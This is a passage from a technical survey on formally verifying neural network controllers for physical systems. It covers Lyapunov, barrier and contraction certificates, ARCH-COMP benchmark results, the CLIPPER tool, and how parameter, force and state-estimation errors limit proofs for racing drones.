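The right-hand side is linear in p and q. Similar inequalities give the upper bounds and other lower bounds. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies these bounds layer by layer to bound a network's gradient between linear functions of the state.

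Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method called LightCROWN in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*. The slope of tanh peaks at zero and falls on both sides, so its exact range over an interval is easy to find. LightCROWN multiplies these exact ranges through the layers instead of relaxing each slope to a linear function. The resulting gradient bounds do not depend on the state, but the researchers report that they are tighter in practice than those from generic linear relaxations.

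### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V must decrease along trajectories. The version of this condition that Li and colleagues check for continuous plants is

∇V(x)·f(x, N(x)) ≤ −κV(x),

where κ is a positive constant. ∇V is a gradient, so when V is a neural network the tool needs the enlarged graph.

The inequality normally holds only where V is below some level c₂, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore use it to prove that at every state in a surrounding box, the inequality holds, V is above c₂, or V is below a small level c₁. For the one-neuron loop with V = x², suppose the box runs from −2 to 2 and c₂ = 1.9² = 3.61. V increases at states between 1.915 and 2, but the statement is still true because V is above c₂ there.

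A second condition keeps trajectories from leaving through the sides of the box by requiring that the closed-loop vector field not point outwards wherever V ≤ c₂ on the box's boundary. If both conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in the box with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

Li and colleagues leave out the states with V below c₁ because a differentiable neural V that is exactly zero at the target and positive all around it is hard to design. Even with V = x², interval arithmetic can't verify the states all the way to zero. On an interval from a to b, its upper bound on x' is b − 2 tanh(a), which is negative only if b is less than 2 tanh(a). Since 2 tanh(a) is less than 2a, each interval's upper end must be less than twice its lower end, and no finite number of such intervals reaches zero.

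The mean value form fills this gap by covering every x within 0.5 of zero. Splitting the range from 0.5 to 1.9 at 0.92, 1.45, 1.79 and 1.89 gives five intervals, and interval evaluation proves that x' is negative on each. Because x' is an odd function of x, it is positive at the corresponding negative values. One derivative bound and five interval evaluations therefore prove that every trajectory starting within 1.9 of zero converges to zero.

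The guaranteed speed of convergence can be very pessimistic. Up to 1.9, the largest κ that works is about 0.013, because the loop is slow near the edge. With that κ, the certificate guarantees that a trajectory from 1.9 gets within 0.01 of zero in about 800 time units, although it actually takes about 10.

Li and colleagues also cover disturbances in systems that advance in discrete steps. If V falls by at least a fraction κ at each step and the disturbance adds at most ν to V, a state that starts in the set where V is below ρ stays there as long as ν ≤ κρ and no step leaves the box. In the one-neuron loop, a small κ near the edge would similarly limit the guarantee to small disturbances.

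### Barrier functions

For avoiding an obstacle, convergence is often unnecessary. A barrier function B is negative at every unsafe state, and its rate of change must satisfy

B' ≥ −αB

wherever B ≥ 0, with α positive. B may decrease, but the permitted rate falls to zero as the state nears the edge, so B cannot become negative. Barrier conditions are therefore easier to meet than Lyapunov conditions, which require progress towards a target.

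A control barrier function B requires only that some permitted control satisfies the inequality at each state. Vertovec and colleagues trained tanh networks to serve as B and checked this requirement. A successful check proves that a safe control exists, but a given neural controller may not choose it. Four of their six benchmarks have no control input. Certifying a particular controller requires substituting u = N(x) into the inequality, as Li and colleagues do, or using B to correct the controller's output during operation.

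Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex, they compute linear bounds on B, its gradient and the plant. The plant bound uses a first-order Taylor expansion with a proven bound on the remainder. If the result is inconclusive, they split the simplex along its longest edge. Splitting along a single axis often helps little, because the inequality couples several state variables.

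The new method verified all six barriers completely. Where dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, finished, it took 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the new method. dReal ran out of time on two others, including a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that the new method verified in 145 seconds. The slowest check took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions. It was presumably the cart-pole, the only benchmark with four state variables. Its network had just two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so the plant can evidently affect verification time more than the size of the network does.

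Zhang and colleagues save work by checking only cells that contain part of the barrier's zero set, the edge of the safe region. They evaluate the barrier at the corners of each grid cell and discard the cell if all the corners have the same sign. This can miss part of the edge. For example, x² + y² − 0.25 is positive at all four corners of the square where x and y range from −1 to 1, but its zero set is a circle inside the square. Zhang and colleagues assume that the barrier is "approximately monotonic" over small cells, which would normally rule this out, but corner values cannot prove that the assumption holds. An interval bound on the barrier over each cell would prevent such misses if the program discarded only cells whose bounds excluded zero.

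### Contraction depends on how one measures distance

Contraction analysis compares trajectories with each other instead of with a target. A small gap δ between two trajectories obeys δ' = J(x)δ, where J is the closed loop's Jacobian. In the one-neuron loop, J is 1 − 2 sech²(x), which is negative only for |x| below 0.881, so the loop is contracting in the ordinary distance only in that region. V = x² can certify any interval strictly inside ±1.915, a range more than twice as wide.

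The controller still works between 0.881 and 1.915. Trajectories starting at 1.5 and 1.6 both converge to zero, but the one from 1.5 initially moves faster, at a speed of 0.310 compared with 0.243, so the gap between them widens before it closes. Contraction in the ordinary distance would require the gap to shrink from the start, whereas V only has to decrease along each trajectory.

A different measure of distance removes the restriction. A contraction metric assigns each state a positive definite matrix M(x), which weights small gaps there. The condition is

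MJ + JᵀM + M' ≤ −2cM,

where M' is the rate of change of M along the trajectory, c is the contraction rate, and the inequality means that the left side minus the right has no positive eigenvalue. With one state variable we can write M = m² and choose

m(x) = x/(2 tanh(x) − x), with m(0) = 1.

This weight grows without limit as x approaches ±1.915. Multiplying it by x' gives exactly −x, so the weighted gap mδ changes at the rate −δ and therefore always shrinks. On the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, m is at most 4.84, so the contraction rate is at least 0.2. The same construction works on any interval strictly inside ±1.915.

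So when a certificate fails, the cause may be the certificate and not the controller. The quadratic function V happened to suit this loop, and the ordinary distance did not. For larger systems, a good metric is usually too hard to write down by hand, so researchers train a second network to represent it.

Contraction is useful when the exact equilibrium is unknown. If the neuron's output is always 0.01 too high, the Jacobian does not change, so the contraction check does not change either. But V = x² then increases between 0 and about 0.01, so a proof that uses V has to leave out that neighbourhood.

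Ripples in the controller can rule out a contraction proof but leave a Lyapunov proof intact. With the earlier 0.01 sin(200x) term added to the controller's output, the loop has equilibria at zero and about ±0.0095. No metric can make the loop contracting over a region containing all three, because trajectories that start at different equilibria never get closer together. V = x² still decreases while |x| is between 1.9 and 0.011, which proves that the state gets close to zero. Contraction is therefore more sensitive than the Lyapunov test to errors in a network's slopes.

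### A pendulum in 256 boxes

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, checks the contraction condition with interval Jacobians. The program bounds every entry of the matrix

A(x) = MJ + JᵀM + M' + 2cM

over a box. It then builds one constant matrix G, with the upper bounds of A on the diagonal and the largest possible magnitudes elsewhere. For any vector v, vᵀAv is at most |v|ᵀG|v|, where |v| replaces each component by its absolute value. If G has no positive eigenvalue, neither does A at any state in the box.

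Taking magnitudes doesn't make the test more conservative with two state variables, because the eigenvalues of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix depend on the off-diagonal entry only through its square. With three variables, it can make the test much more conservative. The 3 × 3 matrix filled with −1 has eigenvalues −3, 0 and 0, so it satisfies the condition. Its G has −1 on the diagonal and +1 elsewhere, which gives an eigenvalue of +1, so the test fails. Splitting the box doesn't help here, because the matrix is already constant.

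Davydov tested the method on an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 softplus neurons each, and the network for the metric had two hidden layers of 32. Training penalised positive eigenvalues of G on a 16 by 16 grid of boxes, starting with a small region and enlarging it whenever the penalty reached zero. After 20,000 rounds of training, the condition held for angles up to 160 degrees from upright and angular velocities up to 5.33 radians per second. The controller could apply four times the largest torque that gravity exerts, which makes the task easier than it would be with a weak motor.

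The proved inequality covers nearly every angle but does not yet give a guarantee for all time. Davydov sets c to zero for simplicity, so the inequality shows only that distances do not grow, though he notes that the analysis also works with positive c. A larger problem is that trajectories can leave the region, and nothing is proved outside it. For example, at 160 degrees with a positive angular velocity, the angle increases at once whatever the torque. Trajectories that start deep inside the region may well stay there, but proving this requires a forward invariant set.

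Li and colleagues make invariance an explicit condition by first verifying an invariant set with a Lyapunov function, then checking contraction inside it. For discrete-time systems, they directly compare the next states of x and a nearby x + δ. This needs no Jacobian, so it also works for ReLU networks. However, the verifier must search over both x and δ, which doubles the number of variables.

### Finding an invariant set with one evaluation

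A box is forward invariant if the closed loop never points outwards on any of its faces. An embedding system can be used to check this by tracking the lower and upper ends of each state variable's range, which makes 2n numbers for n variables. The rate assigned to an upper end is an upper bound on that variable's rate of change over the corresponding face, and the rate assigned to a lower end is a lower bound over the opposite face. If no upper end is increasing and no lower end is decreasing, the box is invariant. The earlier check that the one-neuron loop points inwards at ±1.9 is the simplest case of this test.

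Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, compute these rates by combining a mean value form for the plant with CROWN's linear bounds for the network. This lets the network's stabilising slope cancel the plant's unstable one.

However, many mechanical systems have no invariant box. Their example is a mass with position p, velocity v and a controlled force u:

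p' = v, v' = u.

In the box from −1 to 1 in both variables, the corner p = v = 1 has p' = 1, so the mass leaves the box whatever the force. Adding the limit |p + v| ≤ 1 cuts off that corner and the opposite one, and the force u = −2p − 3v then keeps the mass inside the remaining region. On the face p = 1, the new limit requires v ≤ 0, so p cannot increase. On the face v = 1, v' = −2p − 3 is at most −1 because p ≥ −1. On the face p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate −2(p + v) = −2. The opposite faces follow by symmetry, so the six-sided region is invariant.

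To automate this, Harapanahalli and Coogan treat p, v and p + v as three separate variables and apply the box test to them. On each face, the program uses the known relation between the three to narrow their ranges. The dynamics can be written in these variables in many ways, which give different bounds. On the face p + v = 1, one standard form gives −4/3 instead of the exact −2. Harapanahalli and Coogan found the choice of form crucial in practice, so they let the training program optimise it together with the network's weights.

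### From a segway to 28 vehicles

Harapanahalli and Coogan first trained a controller for a segway with three state variables, allowing each of 11 physical parameters to be wrong by 2 per cent. Training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of compilation. FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of a Lyapunov level set, took 2,758 seconds but produced an invariant set with about 100 times the volume, or nearly five times the width in each direction if the shapes are similar. They suspect the set is larger because FI-ODE can adjust its shape during training, whereas their own method fixes the shape in advance. For an engineer who needs the segway to recover from a strong push, the larger set could easily be worth 45 minutes of computing.

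The method's main advantage is how it scales. In the second test, a line of vehicles shares one ReLU network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each vehicle has a position and a velocity, and a disturbance changes its acceleration by up to 10 per cent.

| Vehicles | State variables | Compilation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 16 | 32 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 28 | 56 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

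With 28 vehicles, the polytope has 168 faces, which is few enough to check, whereas a box in 56 dimensions has about 7 × 10¹⁶ corners. The problem is easier because the vehicles are identical, their sets have the same simple shape, each controller uses measurements from only a few neighbours, and invariance was the only training objective. The result shows that the test is still practical in 56 dimensions, but a strongly coupled plant with 56 state variables could be much harder to certify.

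### Proofs from differential dynamic logic

Engineers can also prove the safety of the physics first, which leaves only a simpler question about the network. Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer (2024) do this with a method called VerSAILLE in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The method uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving properties of programs that interact with differential equations. Proofs in this logic often cover a whole control envelope, a rule that permits many controls in each state, all of them safe.

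Take a car that approaches an obstacle at speed v and may either accelerate at a or brake at b. It chooses again after every period T. Accelerating for one more period is safe if the remaining distance is at least

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b),

which is the distance covered during the period plus the braking distance afterwards. At 20 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, this is 42.8 m. A proof by induction over the periods shows that any controller that brakes whenever the distance is shorter avoids the obstacle forever.

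VerSAILLE uses such a proof to derive a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. In this example, the network must brake in every reachable state where the distance is too short. Checking the condition involves no differential equation, and no error accumulates over time. If the network satisfies the condition, the proof applies to the closed loop for unlimited time.

The condition contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which divides polynomial conditions into linear queries and handles the remaining cases exactly. It works for piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations. They applied both tools to neural networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and, in others, found the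 regions of states where the advice was unsafe.

The method requires a control envelope that someone has already proved safe. Control theory has produced good candidates for cars and aircraft over decades. An envelope can be stricter than safety requires, so a network that fails the check may still be safe.

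## How large a system can the rigorous tools handle?

On standard benchmarks, current tools take seconds to prove finite-time bounds for most neural control loops with four to six state variables. For a quadrotor with twelve, the fastest tool takes half a minute and another takes an hour. Loops with fewer variables are not always easier to verify. Two benchmarks with only four state variables remain unsolved. The invariance proof for a line of identical vehicles, by comparison, covered 56 state variables.

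### The ARCH competition

The best evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, which has had a category for neural controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the seventh round, in which five tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark specifies a plant, one or more trained networks, a set of starting states and a requirement. For each case, a tool reports the requirement as verified, violated or "unknown".

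The organisers run every tool on the same 64-core server and do not rank the results. The teams choose their own settings for each benchmark, so the run times show what experts can achieve with their own tools, and a first-time user would probably do worse.

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses linear bound propagation and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. NNV uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but can place extra linear constraints on the factors, and it uses CORA's methods for nonlinear plants. The newcomer, immrax, combines interval methods with CROWN's linear bounds. It is not in the table below because it assumes that the controller updates continuously, which changes the problem. POLAR-Express did not take part.

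The table gives run times in seconds for verified requirements. "Smaller set" means the team proved the requirement only for a reduced set of starting states, and a dash means the team reported no result.

| Benchmark | States | Hidden layers | Duration (updates) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 1 s (20) | 3.8 | 0.6 | 11 | 99 |
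| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s (50) | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 27 |
| TORA, sigmoid network | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s (10) | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 118 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s (50) | 8.1 | 10 | 16 | unknown |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s (30) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 423 | 129 | unknown | unknown |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 2.0 | 21 | 5.2 | 405 |
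| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s (50) | 30 | 3,485 | smaller set | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s (40) | unknown | – | smaller set | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not stated | 10 s (500) | smaller set | unknown | – | unknown |

The competition had 23 cases, counting different controllers and starting conditions separately. At least one tool settled every case except docking and the cart-pole, which no tool solved for the full starting set. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2024, and the returning tools verified only one more case in 2025.

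### Why cruise control is easy

In the cruise control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s. All five tools proved this, but immrax proved it for a controller that updates continuously.

The plant has six state variables but is almost linear, since its only nonlinear term is a small air drag of 0.0001v². The requirement also leaves a wide margin, since the gap in the worst starting state is 79 m and the required gap is about 52 m. If the following car held its speed, the gap would shrink to about 67 m, still 15 m more than required. An enclosure can therefore be several metres too wide and still prove that the requirement holds.

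### Why docking and the cart-pole are hard

The docking plant is the linear Clohessy–Wiltshire model, with four state variables. The spacecraft's speed must stay below

0.2 + 0.002054d

metres per second, where d is the distance to the target in metres. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this requirement being nonlinear, unlike any other in the competition.

The thin margin between the starting speed and the speed limit may matter just as much. Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 m, and each velocity component can be as high as 0.28 m/s. The highest starting speed is therefore 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403 m/s, so a 2 per cent error in the speed is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach verified the requirement in 4 seconds after its team halved the velocity range, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s,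 below the limit at any distance. The margin is not the only problem, though, because CORA's enclosure grew out of control while the simulated trajectories stayed stable.

In the cart-pole benchmark, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. Between 8 and 10 seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero. Position and angle can start up to 0.1 from zero, so their enclosures must shrink to a hundredth of their original width.

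The controller updates every 0.02 s, or 500 times in all. If each update made the enclosure 1 per cent too wide and these errors compounded, the enclosure would be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 updates and 145 times as wide after 500. CORA verified the requirement in 241 seconds with each starting range cut to 40 per cent of its specified width, which in four dimensions leaves less than 3 per cent of the original set's volume.

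### What makes a loop hard to verify?

Every operation on polynomials takes more computation as the **number of state variables** grows. Wang and colleagues ran POLAR-Express on a system with three state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the network part of the calculation took about 4 seconds. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a smaller network, that part took 317 seconds. The quadrotor calculation also covers more controller updates, but much of the increase probably comes from the larger number of polynomial terms.

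The other six tools in that 2023 comparison failed on the quadrotor. Verisig 2.0 failed after five hours, during the first update, and CORA returned sets that did not contain the simulated trajectories, so they were not valid enclosures. Two years later, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified a similar quadrotor in the competition.

Splitting helps most directly with **a large starting set**. JuliaReach verified the competition's quadrotor in 11 seconds when six of its variables started within 0.004 of zero, but the benchmark allows 0.4. Covering the full set with boxes of the smaller size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes and about 350,000 years of computing at 11 seconds each. CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024 pieces because it could handle much larger ones. It divided three variables into eight parts each and a fourth into two, and left the rest whole.

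Splitting also helps with **strong nonlinearity**, since halving a range cuts the error of a linear approximation to about a quarter. The double pendulum has four state variables that affect one another strongly, and each can start anywhere in a range 0.3 wide. To verify one second of motion, CROWN-Reach split these ranges into 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, while JuliaReach split them into 72 pieces and took 40 minutes. JuliaReach needed no splitting on TORA with the sigmoid network. The only nonlinear term in TORA's plant is 0.1 times the sine of an angle, but its starting ranges are also about a tenth as wide as the double pendulum's, so the two benchmarks do not show how much of the difference comes from nonlinearity.

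**A long horizon** is harder to handle by splitting, because errors still accumulate within each piece. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, many enclosures for long quadrotor flights became infinite even after splitting. The time splitting takes depends on the hardware as well as the number of pieces. On a graphics processor, bounding the ten-joint arm with 512 pieces took only seven times as long as with one.

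The network's activation function affects run time, but which type is fastest to verify depends on the tool. On one two-variable benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that POLAR-Express verified three networks of the same size in 0.2 seconds (ReLU), 1.1 seconds (sigmoid) and 2.7 seconds (tanh). The effect of depth is harder to judge from the competition, because its networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons.

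Training can affect verification time more than the choice of activation does. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. The developers trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 423 seconds and the second in 2.

### Treating the whole loop as one graph

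Most of these tools propagate a set forwards one update at a time, and any relation between variables that they drop along the way is lost. A toy loop shows how much this can matter. At each update, the position p and velocity v change to

p⁺ = p + v, v⁺ = −p.

Suppose p and v both start between −1 and 1. After two updates the position is (p + v) − p = v, so it is still between −1 and 1. A tool that keeps only boxes bounds the position by ±2 after one update and, because of the dependency problem, by ±3 after two. After six updates every trajectory is back where it started, but the box allows positions up to ±21.

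*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids this loss by joining all the updates into one computation graph, with a copy of the network and the plant for each update. Its program, CLIPPER, bounds every nonlinear operation, including those in the plant, above and below by linear functions. It then works backwards from a later state to the starting state, as CROWN does within a network. This gives the exact answer in the toy loop.

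If the bounds are inconclusive, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It splits the problem in two, bounds each part, sets aside the parts it has verified and splits the rest again. It can split the starting set, the range of a state at a later update, or the input range of a neuron. It uses gradients to estimate which split will help most. In tests on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, allowing splits at later updates reduced the volume of the final enclosure by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

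Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 cases from the 2025 competition, but replaced each continuous plant with Euler steps, which can change whether a requirement holds. In TORA, a cart oscillates on a spring, and Euler steps of 0.5 s make an undamped oscillation grow by 12 per cent per step, so it triples over ten steps. Two TORA requirements that hold in the competition fail in the Euler version. The single pendulum's requirement also fails in the Euler version, and immrax found a violation of it when the controller updated continuously.

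The run times in seconds for the eight requirements that remain true are as follows.

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | failed |
| TORA, ReLU network | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | failed |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 | failed | failed |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | failed | 20 | 2.4 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 865 | 265 | failed | failed |
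| Navigation, set-based training | 106 | 7.4 | failed | failed |
| Quadrotor | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Spacecraft docking | failed | failed | failed | failed |

CLIPPER verified six of the eight and CORA five. Akinwande and colleagues report a wider lead, ten cases to eight, but their count includes the false requirements, for which a tool only had to compute reachable sets. CLIPPER's improvement over earlier tools that encode the loop as an integer program is much clearer. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while OvertPoly took 3,941 and OVERTVerify 16,348.

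The comparison is weak evidence about how the tools rank on the original benchmarks. CROWN-Reach verified seven of these eight cases in the competition, but only one here, after Akinwande and colleagues modified it to handle Euler steps. CORA's count dropped from seven to five. Akinwande and colleagues checked the settings of every tool and warn that performance on continuous plants may not carry over to Euler steps.

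### Does this make step-by-step propagation obsolete?

CLIPPER still begins by propagating boxes one update at a time, and computes joint bounds only where the boxes fail to prove the requirement. The joint calculation needs the boxes because a linear approximation of a function is valid only over a known range. If the boxes become huge, so do the approximation errors. Joint bounds also take more computation, because tracing each of 50 states back to the start means passing through 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 updates instead of 50.

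CORA also works forwards one update at a time, but its polynomial zonotopes preserve many of the relations between variables. It produced the smallest final set in six of the 12 cases, compared with two for CLIPPER. A step-by-step method can therefore do well if it does not reduce every set to a box.

The tests also suggest that better network verifiers would help little on these benchmarks. CLIPPER never split a neuron, because most of the error came from the plant. Only seven of the 500 ReLU neurons in the unicycle's network had input ranges that included both positive and negative values during the first pass.

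Large networks are hard to handle even when the plant has few state variables. Akinwande and colleagues also studied a car that brakes for an obstacle using camera images. The plant has only two state variables, distance and speed, but the loop contains a network that generates the images as well as one that controls the brakes. An earlier analysis by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the state space into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 undecided, but 1,105 of the settled cells seem to have needed only a braking-distance argument that does not require analysing the network.

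### What does "unknown" mean?

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues cite a proof that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, even without a plant. Once we fix which neurons in a ReLU network are active, the network is linear and easy to check. But k undecided neurons, which could be either active or inactive, allow up to 2ᵏ combinations, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Particular networks can be much easier. The unicycle's seven undecided neurons allow at most 128 combinations, compared with about 10¹⁵⁰ if all 500 were undecided.

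Wang and colleagues note that adding a nonlinear plant makes the general problem undecidable. No program can determine, for every such system, whether a given state is reachable. A proof may still be possible for a particular controller. If a requirement holds with some margin over a fixed number of updates, a tool can in principle prove it by using small enough pieces, as long as it can also make its integration and rounding errors small enough, but the number of pieces may be far too large in practice.

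The competition's tools are designed to be sound, meaning they never verify a false requirement, but they are incomplete and may fail to prove a true one. "Unknown" means that the tool found no violation but its enclosure was too wide to prove the requirement, so the controller may be safe or unsafe. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the full quadrotor benchmark and CORA did so for one double pendulum, but other tools verified both. Some published comparisons, including that of Akinwande and colleagues, count crashes together with inconclusive results, while Wang and colleagues list them separately.

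Proving that a controller is unsafe can be much easier than proving it safe, because one bad trajectory is enough. The competition's airplane has 12 state variables, yet four tools found a violation in 3 to 36 seconds. CORA computes a rigorous enclosure of the bad trajectory, so numerical error cannot produce a false alarm.

If simulation, splitting and other tools all fail to resolve an "unknown" result, a proof for a smaller starting set may still be useful. In the docking benchmark, JuliaReach's proof applies if each velocity component starts at no more than 0.14 m/s, and an earlier stage of the approach could be designed to meet that limit.

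## What can a valid bound still fail to cover?

A proven bound holds for the equations, ranges and requirement given to the verifier, but the real air, sensors and processor may not match them. The best evidence on how large the mismatch can be comes from quadcopters, which researchers have flown with guidance and control networks since at least 2019.

### Uncertain parameters

The simplest mistake is to use the right equation with a wrong parameter value. Suppose the one-neuron loop's plant is x' = ax + u, and we know only an upper limit on a. The proof has to work for the worst case, so the interval of starting states it can cover shrinks as the limit rises. The interval extends to 1.915 on either side of zero if a is exactly 1, but only to 1.70 if a may reach 1.1 and to 1.34 if a may reach 1.3, and it disappears if a may reach 2.

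A tool can treat the parameter a as an extra state variable with a' = 0, which tracks how each final state depends on a. It can instead use the whole range of a at every instant, which adds no variables. The bounds are then wider because they also cover impossible flights in which, say, the vehicle's mass keeps rising and falling.

The number of coefficients in an expansion grows quickly as variables are added. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose simulator has 30 physical parameters. A fourth-order expansion in those parameters and 16 state variables would have 230,300 coefficients per component, compared with 4,845 for the states alone. Interval methods can cover more parameters at once, but the segway proof described earlier allowed an error of only 2 per cent in each of its 11 parameters.

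### A missing force

Widening the parameter ranges does not help if the equations lack a term. *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control* (Ferede, de Croon and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that sets a quadcopter's rotor speeds directly. In the earlier flights described in *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019), a conventional feedback controller had compensated for model errors and biased state estimates.

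In simulation, the drone flew ten nearly identical laps of a 3 by 4 m rectangle. The real drone lost height when flying forward, sped up and overshot the next waypoint. The flight data showed a mostly nose-down pitching moment that the model could not produce with any choice of parameters.

The researchers retrained the network with three extra inputs for unmodelled roll, pitch and yaw moments. The drone estimated these on board by subtracting the modelled moments from the ones it measured with its gyroscopes. This significantly reduced the overshoot, but the flights still took more time and energy than the simulations. It also changed the closed loop, because the estimates pass through a filter that delays them. A proof for the new controller would have to include that filter.

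A verifier can allow for a missing force by adding an unknown disturbance d to the equations, with a limit ε on its size. If the limit is correct, the real trajectory is among those the verifier covers. In the one-neuron loop with ε = 0.1, every trajectory that starts within 1.79 of zero ends up within 0.101 of it. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to zero but still useful. But a constant disturbance above 0.533 is too strong for the neuron to counteract, and it drives every trajectory that starts within 1.915 of zero to infinity.

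In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) show how to prove such a limit when a neural network approximates dynamics that have a known formula. They divide the states into boxes and replace the formula in each box with a first-order Taylor expansion and a proven bound on its remainder. A network verifier then searches for a state where the network's error is greater than ε. If the remainder bound is wider than ε, they split the box. The bound shrinks with the square of the box's width, so halving ε in a problem with six strongly nonlinear variables would take about eight times as many boxes.

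A valid bound proves that a network is close to a formula. Nobody has an exact formula for the air around a drone, so the limit on any real force that the model leaves out has to come from measurements, and the largest error measured so far may not be the largest possible.

### Model errors in flight

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured how much a controller's training has to allow for such errors. They trained networks to race two quadcopters through gates, varying the simulator's parameters by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent (domain randomisation). The results for the smaller quadcopter, over three 12-second flights with each network, were as follows.

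| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in flight | Mean speed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 6.5 m/s |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 7.1 m/s |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 6.5 m/s |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.4 m/s |

The network trained without parameter variation crashed in only 0.6 per cent of 1,000 simulations, yet it could not fly the real course. A proof that it was safe in the nominal model could have been correct but useless. Varying the parameters during training, known as domain randomisation, fixed this but reduced speed. Domain randomisation provides no proof by itself, but a network trained this way should be more likely to pass a verifier that allows wide parameter ranges.

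In April 2025, a drone flown by a network with three layers of 64 neurons won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three human world champions, reaching 28 m/s. Bahnam and colleagues found that on its fastest lap, the measured forces, moments and motor speeds at times differed from the model by more than the 30 per cent they had allowed in their simulation tests. The drone remained stable, so leaving the assumed range does not mean that a controller will fail, but a proof for that range would no longer have applied.

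Fast controllers are especially likely to leave the range the bound covers. As *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (2023) explains, aggressive commands push a drone towards the edge of its flight envelope, where its dynamics are hardest to predict.

### Errors in the estimated state

The proofs described so far mostly assume that the controller receives the true state. A real controller receives an estimate, so its output is N(x + e), where e is the estimation error. A verifier can handle this by letting e take any value in a given range. In the one-neuron loop with errors of up to 0.1, trajectories that start within 1.89 of zero end up within 0.201 of it. This final bound is about twice the largest error because near zero the loop is x' = x − 2(x + e), which settles at x = −2e if e is constant. With a slope of −3 instead of −2 it would settle at −1.5e, so in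 this loop a steeper controller would reduce the effect of a constant sensor error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents a method for finding the states from which the worst permitted errors can cause a failure.

In the Abu Dhabi races, the estimation errors were sometimes too large for any useful range to cover. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the filter that combined the sensor readings lost track of the drone. The network that won the time trial crashed in two of its first four flights for this reason. Bahnam and colleagues then programmed the filter to use accelerations predicted by the drone model whenever the readings differed too much from them, and the next three flights succeeded. This is weak evidence, because even with a 50 per cent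 crash rate, three successes in a row would happen one time in eight. More convincingly, when the researchers ran the new filter on data from a crashed flight, it correctly predicted that the drone would hit the gate.

A verifier could include the filter in the loop instead of assuming a range for its error, but this adds many variables. A Kalman filter that estimates 15 quantities also updates 120 variances and covariances, while the largest plants in the verification competition have 12 state variables.

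### Cameras

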